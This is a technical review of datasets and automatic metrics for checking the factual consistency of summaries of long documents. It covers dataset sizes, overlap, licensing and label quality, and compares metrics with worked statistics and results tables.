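Koh and colleagues took 34 documents, half scientific papers and half government reports, and summarised each with 12 versions of BART and PEGASUS, two models from 2020. The labels for all 4,190 sentences are on GitHub. Six of the 12 versions worked from source sentences that the researchers had selected using the reference summary. A system in normal use has no reference summary, so half of the summaries were made from unrealistic input. On average, 35% of the summaries of scientific papers and 81% of the summaries of government reports contained an error. The government summaries were also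 much longer, which gave the models more chances to make an error.

*LONGEVAL* covers 20 science-fiction stories and 20 biomedical papers. People wrote 40 of its 120 summaries, and four models of BART's generation wrote the other 80. Krishna and colleagues released the labels for every clause, their templates and their labelling software, so another team can repeat the protocol on new summaries.

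LongSciVerify, which is also on GitHub, has labels for only three sentences of each summary. The summaries average seven to nine sentences, so most have no label. If one sentence out of nine is unsupported, a random sample of three misses it two times out of three. Zhong and Litman suspect that this sampling makes the scores for whole summaries less accurate.

Ramprasad and colleagues had two attorneys label 100 summaries of bills and two doctors label 100 summaries of biomedical papers. The summaries come from Flan-T5-XL and GPT-3.5 and average three or four sentences. According to Zhong and Litman, agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 for the attorneys and 0.11 for the doctors. The rarity of errors may explain part of the low agreement, but researchers still shouldn't rely on any single label.

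*UniSumEval* has the most labelled sentences of the nine datasets. Its long-document part contains 5,299, of which 392 have errors. The summaries come from nine models, ranging from BART and T5 to GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1. The crowd workers who labelled the sentences reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. Their labels are stricter about interpretation than some others. For example, they marked GPT-4's statement that a story explores isolation, adaptation and the ethical dilemmas of colonisation as unsupported, whereas Subbiah and colleagues told their judges to ignore such commentary. The dataset is on GitHub.

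LegalSumm is the smallest of the nine. Two volunteers with law degrees and at least four years of professional experience compared each summary with the court opinion and an expert-written summary, then chose one of four ratings. They discussed their disagreements with one of the researchers and resolved all but two. Zhong and Litman averaged the ratings and converted the averages to yes-or-no labels, so a moderate inconsistency counts the same as a severe one. They published their models and the models' outputs, but other researchers may have to ask them for the legal experts' labels.

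*FABLES* contains 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books. Kim and colleagues released the summaries, the labels and the readers' explanations and quotations. *FABLES* is the only one of the nine datasets with book-length sources, but nearly every claim has a label from only one reader.

Costa-jussà and colleagues at Meta built *LCFO* (Long Context and Form Output) from 252 English documents, including Supreme Court opinions, European Union laws, United Nations papers, novels, television scripts and encyclopedia articles. Professional writers, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 summarised each document at about 20%, 10% and 5% of its length. The researchers then had 287 native English speakers with language-related degrees rate the summaries. Among other ratings, these annotators scored how far the source supports the summary, from 0 to 4. The dataset is free to download from Hugging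 Face.

*LCFO* covers more fields than the other datasets, but its whole-summary ratings can't show where an error is, even in the longest summaries, which have about 960 words.

Some other datasets come close to meeting the same need. Zhang, Feng and Zhou used TofuEval, with 4,903 labelled sentences, and MSumBench, a 2025 dataset with 5,367. TofuEval draws on collections of interviews and meetings that also appear in *UniSumEval*, where the transcripts average only 1,618 and 978 words. MSumBench includes medical research and public meetings. *STORYSUMM* has unusually well-checked labels, but its stories are short. *LongNovel* has long sources, but most of its labels come from planted errors and from models.

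The licence in a public dataset's repository determines whether a company may train a product on the labels or a researcher may publish a corrected version. The source documents can have separate terms.

### Datasets that share the same labels

DiverSumm reuses 293 of the 408 summaries of government reports and scientific papers that Koh and colleagues had labelled. These make up 52% of DiverSumm and 72% of the earlier dataset. If a metric does well on both datasets, most of the second result repeats the first. A developer who tunes a metric on one dataset and tests it on the other is testing it partly on examples used to tune it.

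Anyone who uses DiverSumm for its long sources should also check their length. Its government reports average 2,008 words, while those in the collection they come from average 7,551. Koh and colleagues used only 17 reports, so they may have happened to draw short ones. DiverSumm may instead contain shortened texts. If so, the texts could lack the evidence for some summary sentences labeled as supported, and a metric would lose points for correctly rejecting those sentences.

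DiverSumm is still convenient because it puts five kinds of source into one format. It also has 270 summaries that do not come from Koh and colleagues, but two thirds of them have short sources.

### How to read the size of a dataset

A dataset's size can refer to the number of sources, distinct summaries, labelled units or individual labels. Bishop and colleagues describe LongSciVerify as "270 annotated summaries", but it has only 90 distinct summaries, each counted three times because three people judged it. The dataset also happens to have 270 labelled sentences.

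| Dataset | Sources | Distinct summaries | Labelled units | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongSciVerify | 30 | 90 | 270 sentences | 810 |
| Koh and colleagues | 34 | 408 | 4,190 sentences | 12,570 |
| *FABLES* | 26 | 130 | 3,158 claims | 3,158 |
| *LCFO* | 250 | 3,000 | 3,000 summaries | 9,000 |

The figures for *LCFO* leave out two documents that the researchers excluded, and count each of the three summary lengths separately. The figure for *FABLES* counts one label per claim.

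The figure of 120 summaries in *LONGEVAL* is similarly confusing. Krishna and colleagues count 120 distinct summaries, including human-written ones. Bishop and colleagues also report 120 annotated summaries, but they mean only the biomedical part, which has 40 distinct machine summaries with three judges each.

Extra judges make a label more reliable but don't add new summaries. Extra summaries of the same source add less than summaries of new sources, because they tend to be hard or easy together. Statisticians estimate how many independent summaries a dataset is worth with this formula:

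effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of summaries, m is the number per source, and ρ measures how similar the scores of two summaries of the same source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Koh and colleagues have 408 summaries, with 12 per source. If ρ is 0.2, their dataset contains about as much information on how often models make errors as 128 summaries, each of a different document. This loss of information matters less when comparing two models, because both summarize the same documents and the difficulty of each document largely cancels out.

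In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman combined two parts of DiverSumm, the machine summaries in *LONGEVAL*, the set by Ramprasad and colleagues and the long part of *UniSumEval*. This pool has 1,553 distinct summaries, but not all of the sources are long:

| Average length of the sources | Summaries in the pool |
|---|---|
| about 1,000 words | 194 |
| about 1,600 to 2,000 words | 541 |
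| about 3,200 to 4,400 words | 379 |
| about 6,100 to 7,500 words | 439 |

Almost half of the summaries come from groups whose sources average about 2,000 words or less. A judge can read a text of that length in under ten minutes. Only the last two rows, with 818 summaries, exceed the threshold of 3,000 tokens (roughly 2,250 English words) that Koh and colleagues used in their survey.

The lengths are approximate. For the biomedical sources in *LONGEVAL*, Zhong and Litman give an average of 3,158 words in one of their two papers and 3,888 in the other. Programs can differ in how they count punctuation, numbers and formulas, so a difference of a few hundred words between two datasets may come only from the counting method.

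The number of errors in a dataset matters more than the number of summaries for testing whether a metric finds errors. The two parts of DiverSumm with sentence labels contain 320 sentences with errors, and the long part of *UniSumEval* contains 392. In *FABLES*, readers marked 247 claims as unfaithful. Of these 959 sentences and claims, only about a dozen come from Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate model in *FABLES*.

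### Why researchers rarely publish labels

The best evidence on why so few labels exist is a survey by Krishna and colleagues. It covered 162 papers from June 2018 to September 2022 that tested a summarisation system on at least one of eight datasets with long summaries. Of these, 101 included no human evaluation of summaries, and another 17 had people judge only short ones. Together these make up 73% of the papers.

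That left 44 papers with human judgements of long summaries, and few of them had enough detail for anyone to check or reuse the results:

| Practice | Papers, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| More than one judge per summary | 33 |
| Human evaluation on more than one dataset | 14 |
| Agreement between judges reported | 12 |
| Any statistical analysis | 12 |
| Instructions or interface described | 9 |
| Raw labels released | 2 |

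Krishna and colleagues wanted to reuse ratings of biomedical summaries, but none of the papers with such ratings had released them. When they emailed the researchers, some replied that they had lost access to the data, and others mentioned compliance problems. Two teams sent a few examples. Krishna and colleagues then paid for new ratings. The replies concern only the biomedical papers, so they don't show how common each reason is across the field.

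If the 42 teams that did not release their labels judged 30 summaries each, about 1,260 labelled summaries are missing from the public data, nearly as many as the 1,553 in the pool. Most would be of limited use for finding errors, because only six of the 44 teams collected judgements of anything smaller than a whole summary.

Researchers can avoid some compliance problems by planning for publication before they hire annotators. Ding and colleagues, for example, made sure all their annotators knew the data would become public. A team that doesn't do this may have to contact every annotator again years later, or keep the labels private.

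All nine datasets in the first table came out after the survey's end date of September 2022, so researchers have become more willing to share. Cost still limits how much they can share. A team that spends $40 to annotate each summary, as Kim and colleagues did, will rarely annotate thousands.

Researchers also overlook datasets that already exist. Bishop and colleagues wrote that *LONGEVAL* was the only public dataset of its kind that they could find, but Koh and colleagues had announced theirs in December 2022. Bishop and colleagues also cite a survey of long-document summarisation by some members of Koh's team. They may have missed the dataset partly because it has no name and the title of its paper, *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, mentions neither labels nor factual consistency.

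In 2025, Zhong and Litman's *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* described the sentence labels in DiverSumm as the only ones available for summaries of long documents, although *UniSumEval*, which has more labelled sentences, had appeared in September 2024. They used it in their next paper. A shared, regularly updated list of datasets would take far less work than collecting the same kind of label twice.

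### Copyright and private documents

Researchers who are willing to publish their labels may still be unable to publish the sources. Kim and colleagues cannot release the text of the 26 books in *FABLES* because of copyright. Anyone checking a label or testing a metric on the dataset has to buy the books and convert them to plain text. Kim and colleagues kept everything in the electronic files, including the pages before and after the story, so removing those pages could leave a claim about the author without support.

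Copyright also influences which documents researchers choose. Works by the US government have no copyright in the United States, which may help explain why government reports and bills recur in these datasets. Scientific papers are also common because many are free to read online. These documents are easy to share, but they are not necessarily the ones where readers most need accurate summaries.

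Medical and legal documents raise problems of privacy as well as ownership. The clinicians who worked for Chung and colleagues checked summaries against patients' hospital records. Nobody can publish such records without first removing whatever identifies the patients, and a long record contains many dates, places and family details that could identify them. If researchers delete or change these details, a summary that was correct may no longer match its source.

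Court opinions are usually public, but a large collection of them can still have conditions attached. Zhong and Litman obtained the opinions for LegalSumm through an agreement with the Canadian Legal Information Institute, and another team would probably need its own to work with the full texts. The rest of a court file, such as witness statements and medical reports, is often harder to obtain than the opinion.

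Researchers can publish labels without the sources, as Kim and colleagues did. Outsiders can then study what kinds of error the judges reported but can't check whether the judges were right. Researchers can instead give approved users access to both the labels and the sources on a secure computer, which permits full checking but requires each user to apply and wait.

### Labels for outdated models

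Summaries in a dataset become less representative as models improve, even though their labels remain as correct as when they were assigned. All the summaries in the dataset by Koh and colleagues come from BART and PEGASUS, and Zhong and Litman point out that researchers still use its labels as a main reference for testing evaluators based on much stronger models.

Older models also generated much of the pool of 1,553 summaries. All 373 summaries from DiverSumm and LONGEVAL come from systems that predate large language models. If the nine models in UniSumEval contributed equally, BART and T5 would add about 218 more, bringing the older models' share to 38%. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1, the newest models in the pool, would account for 14%.

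The errors in the two largest parts of the pool differ in kind:

| Type of error | DiverSumm | *UniSumEval*, long part |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person, thing or number | 117 | 50 |
| Content that is not in the source | 48 | 212 |
| Unreadable grammar | 83 | no such label |
| Whole sentence contradicts the source | no such label | 103 |
| Other | 72 | 27 |
| Total | 320 | 392 |

About a quarter of the errors in DiverSumm are sentences too ungrammatical to understand, which current models almost never write. Content from outside the source accounts for 15% of the errors in DiverSumm and 54% in UniSumEval. The datasets use different categories, sources and judges, so the table can't show how much of the change is due to the models. Zhong and Litman also looked at examples and concluded that errors have shifted from surface problems towards misunderstandings of the text.

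In one of their examples, a GPT-3.5 summary calls Starrett Blade "a space pirate". The story opens with Devil Garrett, the most feared of the space pirates, trapping Blade, and only later makes clear that Blade hunts pirates. A judge who checks only the opening could easily accept the mistake. A metric that detects garbled sentences well may still miss errors like this one.

*FABLES* uses newer models but an older method of summarising. Kim and colleagues had each model summarise a book in pieces and then merge the partial summaries. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral, each piece had at most 2,048 tokens, so an average book was split into about 60 pieces. A model that reads chapter 30 without having seen chapter 2 can confuse characters in ways that a model given the whole book might not. Claude 3 Opus worked with pieces of up to 180,000 tokens, long enough to fit most of the books whole,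 which may explain part of its lead over the others.

Source documents also become less useful with age. Most of the books in *FABLES* were too recent for the models of the time to have seen in training, but newer models may well have seen them. If one of these models summarizes one of the books, it may take a correct fact from an online review instead of from the text. Costa-jussà and colleagues warn that the documents in *LCFO* may also be in models' training data, although they chose recent documents where they could.

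Researchers could extend a dataset by having the same judges label new summaries of the sources they already know. This would save most of the reading time, as long as the judges still remember the text. Researchers could also see how errors change between generations of models, because the documents and rules would stay the same. But models would still have seen some of the sources before, so each update would also need some new documents.

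### What is still missing

The sources in all nine datasets are in English. Koh and colleagues warn that their protocol may not carry over to other languages, because their judges relied on the rules of English grammar. *LongNovel* includes Chinese novels, but people checked only about a third of its test summaries. Many languages leave out pronouns or mark time differently from English, so a model could misstate who did something or when in ways that don't appear in an English dataset.

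The range of fields is also narrow. Three collections, of biomedical papers, government reports and science-fiction stories, supply 919 of the 1,553 summaries in the pool, or 59%. *LCFO* adds variety but has no labels finer than the whole summary. None of the nine datasets covers company accounts, contracts, engineering reports or complete court files, although businesses and courts have good reason to summarise these.

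The datasets also leave a large gap in source length. Apart from *FABLES*, whose books average roughly 90,000 words, no part of the nine datasets has sources that average more than about 7,500. A 90-page audit report, with perhaps 40,000 words, falls in between. *LongNovel* has sources in this range, but they are fiction. Researchers therefore can't tell from these datasets whether judges and metrics get worse gradually as documents grow longer or suddenly beyond some length.

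The newest summaries in the nine datasets come from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and have only whole-summary ratings. The newest summaries with labels on single statements are those in *FABLES*, from February 2024. Liu and colleagues collected ratings for 2026 models, but those ratings don't identify the unsupported statements. To collect even 100 errors from a model that gets 98% of its claims right, judges would have to check about 5,000 claims, more than one and a half times the number in *FABLES*.

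## Testing automatic metrics against human labels

To test an automatic metric, researchers combine the judges' labels into one result per summary, use the metric to score the same summaries against their sources, and calculate a statistic for how closely the two sets of results match. The choice of statistic can change which metric ranks highest.

### Five summaries, five statistics

Suppose that judges and a metric have both scored five summaries of the county water audit:

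| Summary | Share of claims the judges accepted | All-or-nothing label | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | consistent | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95 | inconsistent | 0.95 |
| C | 0.90 | inconsistent | 0.70 |
| D | 0.80 | inconsistent | 0.75 |
| E | 0.60 | inconsistent | 0.40 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two columns of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

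Here x is the judges' score, y is the metric's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. For these summaries r is 0.93. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the scores, which gives 0.80. Kendall's tau compares the summaries in pairs. The judges and the metric put eight of the ten pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.60. All three numbers describe the same data, so a tau of 0.60 in one paper may be as good a result as a Pearson correlation of 0.93 in another.

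Two other statistics use the yes-or-no labels. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen consistent summary scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Summary A scores higher than C, D and E but not B, so the area is 75%. Guessing would give 50%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that the metric accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects. The metric counts as accepting a summary if it scores it above a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the metric accepts A, the only consistent summary, and rejects only E of the four inconsistent ones, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 25%) / 2, or 62.5%. With a cut-off of 0.8, it also rejects C and D, and its balanced accuracy rises to 87.5%, although the metric's scores are the same.

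### What a few dozen summaries can decide

The human scores are uncertain, because other judges might have given different labels. To measure how this uncertainty affects Pearson's correlation, Krishna and colleagues resampled their judges. For each summary, they drew three judges at random from the three who had scored it, allowing repeats, so one judge might count twice and another not at all. They then recalculated the correlation, repeated the whole process many times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

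On the biomedical papers, the range of plausible values for a metric's correlation with human judgments averaged 0.35 wide with whole-summary ratings and 0.15 with clause labels. If the measured correlation was 0.30, the true correlation could be from about 0.12 to 0.48 with the ratings, and from about 0.22 to 0.38 with the clause labels.

This range covers only the uncertainty from the choice of judges, because every round used the same summaries. A different set of summaries would also have given a different correlation. The next table shows the usual 95% range from this second source of uncertainty for a measured Pearson correlation of 0.30, assuming the summaries are independent.

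| Number of summaries | 95% range |
|---|---|
| 40 | −0.01 to 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.09 to 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

With forty summaries, researchers can tell an excellent metric from a useless one, but they can rarely rank two mediocre ones. The uncertainty is usually greater than the sample size implies, since most datasets include several summaries of each source.

Disagreement between judges also lowers the correlation between a metric and the human scores. Random errors in the human scores multiply this correlation, on average, by the square root of the scores' reliability. The alpha of 0.61 for the biomedical summaries implies a reliability of roughly 0.82 for the average of three judges, so even a perfect metric would reach a correlation of only about 0.91. Most of the metrics tested below fall so far short of this that random errors in the human scores can't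 be the main reason for the gap.

### Early metrics and long sources

In 2022, Koh and colleagues tested 14 metrics on their 408 summaries of scientific papers and government reports. The table gives the Pearson correlation between some of these metrics and the share of sentences that judges rated consistent.

| Metric | What it does | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | counts words shared with a reference | −0.08 | −0.12 |
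| ROUGE-2 | counts word pairs shared with a reference | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| FEQA | compares answers to generated questions | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| FactCC | classifies text as consistent or not | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| SummaC | tests whether source sentences entail summary sentences | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore, original | measures how probable the summary is | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned | the same, after training on similar documents | 0.32 | 0.51 |

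None of the ROUGE correlations differed reliably from zero. FEQA's low scores may partly reflect missing evidence, because it could not process a long source and the researchers instead gave it sentences selected to match the reference summary.

BARTScore uses BART, a model that predicts a text one token at a time. The score is the average log probability that BART assigns to the summary's tokens:

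BARTScore = (1/m) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, d)

Here m is the number of tokens in the summary, yₜ is the token at position t, and d is the source. A low score means that BART assigns the summary a low probability given the source. BARTScore was poor at detecting wrong names and numbers, perhaps because BART assigns a high probability to related names from the same document. SummaC was better at detecting these errors but worse at detecting false links between sentences. Averaging the two metrics raised the correlations to 0.38 and 0.59.

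Bishop and colleagues adapted BARTScore to sources longer than BART can read. Their metric, LongDocFACTScore, finds the three source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and adds the sentence before and after each one. It then calculates BARTScore for each of these passages, keeps the highest result, and averages over the summary:

score = (1/J) Σⱼ max(BARTScore(sⱼ | p₁), BARTScore(sⱼ | p₂), BARTScore(sⱼ | p₃))

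J is the number of sentences in the summary, sⱼ is one of them, and p₁ to p₃ are the passages for that sentence. Scoring every source sentence instead of three increased the time for 15 summaries from 8 to 134 seconds and slightly lowered the agreement with judges.

On the LongSciVerify summaries of arXiv papers, LongDocFACTScore reached a Kendall's tau of 0.61 with the judges' labels, compared with 0.49 for BARTScore alone. With 45 summaries, the 95% ranges are about 0.47 to 0.72 and 0.32 to 0.63, so the improvement is likely but not certain. On the 40 biomedical summaries from Krishna and colleagues, LongDocFACTScore reached only 0.29, and ROUGE-2 did about as well at 0.26. ROUGE-2 compared each summary with the source in this test, not with a reference, so it mostly measured how many word pairs the summary copied.

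### Language models that check claims against a book

By 2024, some models could take a whole novel as input. Kim and colleagues used two of them to verify claims about seven books, each under 125,000 tokens. Human readers had accepted 654 of these claims and rejected 69.

A model that accepted all 723 claims would be right 90% of the time without finding a single error. Kim and colleagues therefore used F1, calculated separately for each label. For rejected claims it is

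F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of errors the model finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of errors it misses. F1 is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that finds no errors.

| Model | Text it received | F1, unfaithful claims | F1, faithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | none | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | the reader's quotations | 0.259 | 0.675 |
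| GPT-4-Turbo | five retrieved passages | 0.249 | 0.779 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | whole book | 0.386 | 0.932 |
| Claude 3 Opus | whole book | 0.582 | 0.955 |

Judging by its two scores, Claude 3 Opus found 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 31 faithful ones. That is 59% of the errors, but the 95% range is wide, about 48% to 71%, because there were so few errors. The reader's quotations helped GPT-4-Turbo less than the whole book did, even though the reader knew where the evidence was. Many of the quotations make little sense without the surrounding text.

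Claude 3 Opus had the most trouble with claims that were not about the plot, required common sense, or confused one character with another. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The small number of errors would limit a test of newer models just as much.

### Eleven metrics on four datasets

Zhong and Litman compared 11 metrics on the same four datasets, and their results show how much a metric's rank depends on the test. Three are specialised checkers, models trained to decide whether a text supports a statement. Four use language models, including Bespoke-MiniCheck, which was trained for fact-checking. The other four adjust the scores of MiniCheck or Bespoke-MiniCheck according to the structure of the text. Two of these, called StructScore, also divide the source into segments.

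The table shows each metric's Pearson correlation with the share of sentences or clauses that judges accepted. The last column covers only the *UniSumEval* summaries written by GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1.

| Metric | DiverSumm | Ramprasad and colleagues | *LONGEVAL* | *UniSumEval* | *UniSumEval*, three strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
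| AlignScore | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| MiniCheck | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| FineSurE | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| MiniCheck, reweighted | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| StructScore with MiniCheck | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
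| Bespoke-MiniCheck, reweighted | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| StructScore with Bespoke-MiniCheck | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

No metric did best on every dataset. Bespoke-MiniCheck came first on LONGEVAL and second to last on DiverSumm. INFUSE had a correlation of 0.72 on LONGEVAL but 0.05 on UniSumEval. A developer who reported results on just one of these datasets could make almost any of the metrics look good or bad.

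The ranking of metrics also depends on the statistic used. On *LONGEVAL*, INFUSE had the lowest correlation of all 11 metrics but the largest area under the curve, at 96.5%. The published percentages fit a split of five summaries without errors and 75 with at least one, so the area depends on how each metric scored just five summaries. Ranking by area and ranking by correlation gave nearly the same order on *UniSumEval* and DiverSumm, but unrelated orders on the other two datasets.

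Balanced accuracy was low for a different reason. On DiverSumm, GPT-4o had an area under the curve of 82% but a balanced accuracy of only 53%. Zhong and Litman averaged each metric's sentence scores and used a cut-off of 0.5, while the human label required every sentence to be supported. If a metric scores one sentence out of 15 as 0 and the rest as 1, the average is 0.93 and the summary counts as accepted, even if the judges rejected the same sentence.

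The last column of the table is the most relevant to current summaries, and only Gemini's correlation there differed reliably from zero. On summaries by BART and T5, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54 and Gemini's was 0.59. The newer summaries may contain subtler errors. But when nearly all the summaries have few or no errors, the human scores barely vary, and a few false alarms can produce a low correlation even for a metric that can find mistakes.

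Results for single sentences avoid this problem. The following table covers the 5,299 sentences in the long part of *UniSumEval*, of which judges rejected 392. The numbers found are calculated from the published rates for each error type.

| Metric | Sentences flagged | Rejected sentences found | Share of flags that match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 904 | 154 (39%) | 17% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, reweighted | 1,179 | 253 (65%) | 21% |
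| FineSurE | 1,129 | 285 (73%) | 25% |

FineSurE, which prompts a language model to assess each sentence and name the type of error, found almost twice as many of the errors as AlignScore. But the judges found nothing wrong with three out of four of the sentences it flagged. Such a metric could help a human checker decide where to look, but its count of errors would be nearly three times too high.

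Zhong and Litman also describe errors that most of the metrics missed. One was the claim in a T5 summary that "Map is a chronic debilitating disease in ruminants". In the source, MAP is the cause of Johne's disease, not the disease itself. Only GPT-4o and Gemini detected the mistake.

### Changing the order or the wording

A metric's output should not depend on the order of the documents in the source. Wan, Vig and colleagues tested this on a metric based on GPT-4o in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2025). They ranked the documents or sections in each source by their similarity to the summary and moved the most similar ones to the beginning, middle or end. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent.

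| Dataset | Original order | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| Chemistry papers | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| Biomedical papers | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| MultiNews articles | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DiverseSumm articles | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The largest change was 7.8 points, on MultiNews, whose articles have no natural order. Wan and colleagues conclude that the model attends less to the middle of its input. The evidence for this is weak, because the averages for the three new orders differ by less than two points (63.3% for the beginning, 61.7% for the middle and 63.1% for the end). MultiNews also has only 90 labelled summaries, so a change in about seven verdicts could produce the 7.8-point difference. Repeated runs with the documents in the same order would show how much the verdicts vary from run to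 run.

Wan and colleagues recommend checking each summary sentence against one document or section at a time and keeping the highest score, so the order of the documents or sections doesn't matter. Across eight datasets, GPT-4o averaged 63.3% this way and 64.1% with the full source. This approach makes sense when one passage is enough to support a statement, but it can fail when the support is split, as in the audit report, where the fall in complaints is on page 71 and the dates are on page 12.

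Rewording a summary without changing its meaning should not affect its score. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used GPT-4o to alter summaries of science-fiction stories, European human rights judgments and computer science papers in seven ways. The model paraphrased, simplified or shortened the summaries, replaced words with synonyms, used a smaller vocabulary, added an unrelated sentence from the source, or restated facts as equivalent negatives. For example, "The county replaced 41 of its 60 lead supply pipes" could become "The county did not replace 19 of its 60 lead supply pipes."

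All six metrics tested were sensitive to some of the changes. AlignScore dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased, shortened or negated the legal summaries. UniEval, which evaluates summaries by answering yes-or-no questions, dropped on negated summaries in all three fields. Bespoke-MiniCheck was the most stable, though it also had trouble with negation in the legal texts.

Scores also depended on how much source text the metric received. For each summary sentence, Mujahid and colleagues retrieved similar source sentences and varied how many neighbouring sentences they included. On the original legal summaries, AlignScore averaged 0.36 with no neighbours and 0.64 with two on each side. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean "60% consistent", and scores from two set-ups of the same metric are not comparable.

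This kind of test needs no human labels, so it is inexpensive to run on long documents. It can reveal unstable metrics, but passing it doesn't show that a metric is accurate, because one that gave every summary the same score would also pass. Mujahid and colleagues did not compare the metrics with human judgements, and they used only an automatic check to confirm that the rewordings kept their meaning. Some of the drops in score could therefore be correct responses to errors that GPT-4o introduced.

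### Newer models on novels

*LongNovel* reports scores for newer models on sources of up to about 100,000 tokens. Each model read the source and the summary, then rated the summary's consistency from 0 to 5, with 3 or more counting as consistent. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent by approximate source length.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
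| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |

The researchers report that scores generally fall as sources get longer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher on the longer ones. The two longest groups have only 100 summaries each. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% range is 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2, so the data don't clearly separate the two models. Stronger models have since come out, so these scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

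The researchers also tried splitting each summary into short segments, checking every segment against matching passages, and accepting the summary only if all segments passed. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 68% to 51%, while GPT-5.2's stayed about the same, going from 81% to 83%. Under this rule, a model that wrongly flags even an occasional segment will reject most long summaries.

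After training on similarly made summaries, Qwen3-8B, a small model, did about as well as GPT-5.2. This result may not hold for natural errors labelled by people, because most of the labels come from planted errors and other models.

### When the metric is right and the judges are wrong

All these statistics treat the reference labels as correct. If a metric flags an error that the judges overlooked, the test counts it as a false alarm.

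Suppose 10 out of 100 claims lack support and the judges found only five of them. A perfect metric flags all ten. Measured against the judges' labels, its F1 on unsupported claims is 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 5 + 0), or 0.67, and its balanced accuracy is 97%. A worse metric that flags only the five errors the judges found gets an F1 of 1.0 and a balanced accuracy of 100%. The worse metric therefore ranks first, and F1 exaggerates the gap because errors are rare.

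Subbiah and colleagues show the effect with real labels in their study of short stories. They measured balanced accuracy twice, first against the labels of their three freelancers and then against expanded labels that included errors found by other groups.

| Checker | Against the freelancers' labels | Against the expanded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the researchers | 68.7% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4, checking extracted claims | 67.1% | 65.3% |

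GPT-4 scored almost as well as the researchers against the freelancers' labels, but the researchers had lost points for flagging 19 errors that the freelancers had missed. The expanded labels probably overstate the researchers' accuracy, because the researchers compiled them. GPT-4's score hardly changed with these labels. It gained points for 11 of the 21 summaries that it had seemed to reject wrongly, which did contain errors, but lost points for accepting 14 other faulty summaries that the freelancers had also missed.

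No metric in that 2024 study exceeded 70%, even though the stories were short. UniEval came closest, with 69% on the 33 summaries that the researchers used to choose its cut-off. It scored 54% on the other 63 against the expanded labels, so researchers should choose a cut-off on one set of summaries and report results on another.

The same doubt applies to the 844 sentences in *UniSumEval* that FineSurE flagged and the judges had accepted. If a tenth of them contain errors, the share of correct flags rises from 25% to 33%, and the dataset has 476 errors instead of 392. Researchers could estimate how many contain errors by having new judges recheck a random sample of them, mixed with undisputed sentences, without seeing the metric's verdict. They would also need to recheck sentences that both the judges and the metric had accepted, because errors missed by both make the metric's detection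 rate look higher than it is.
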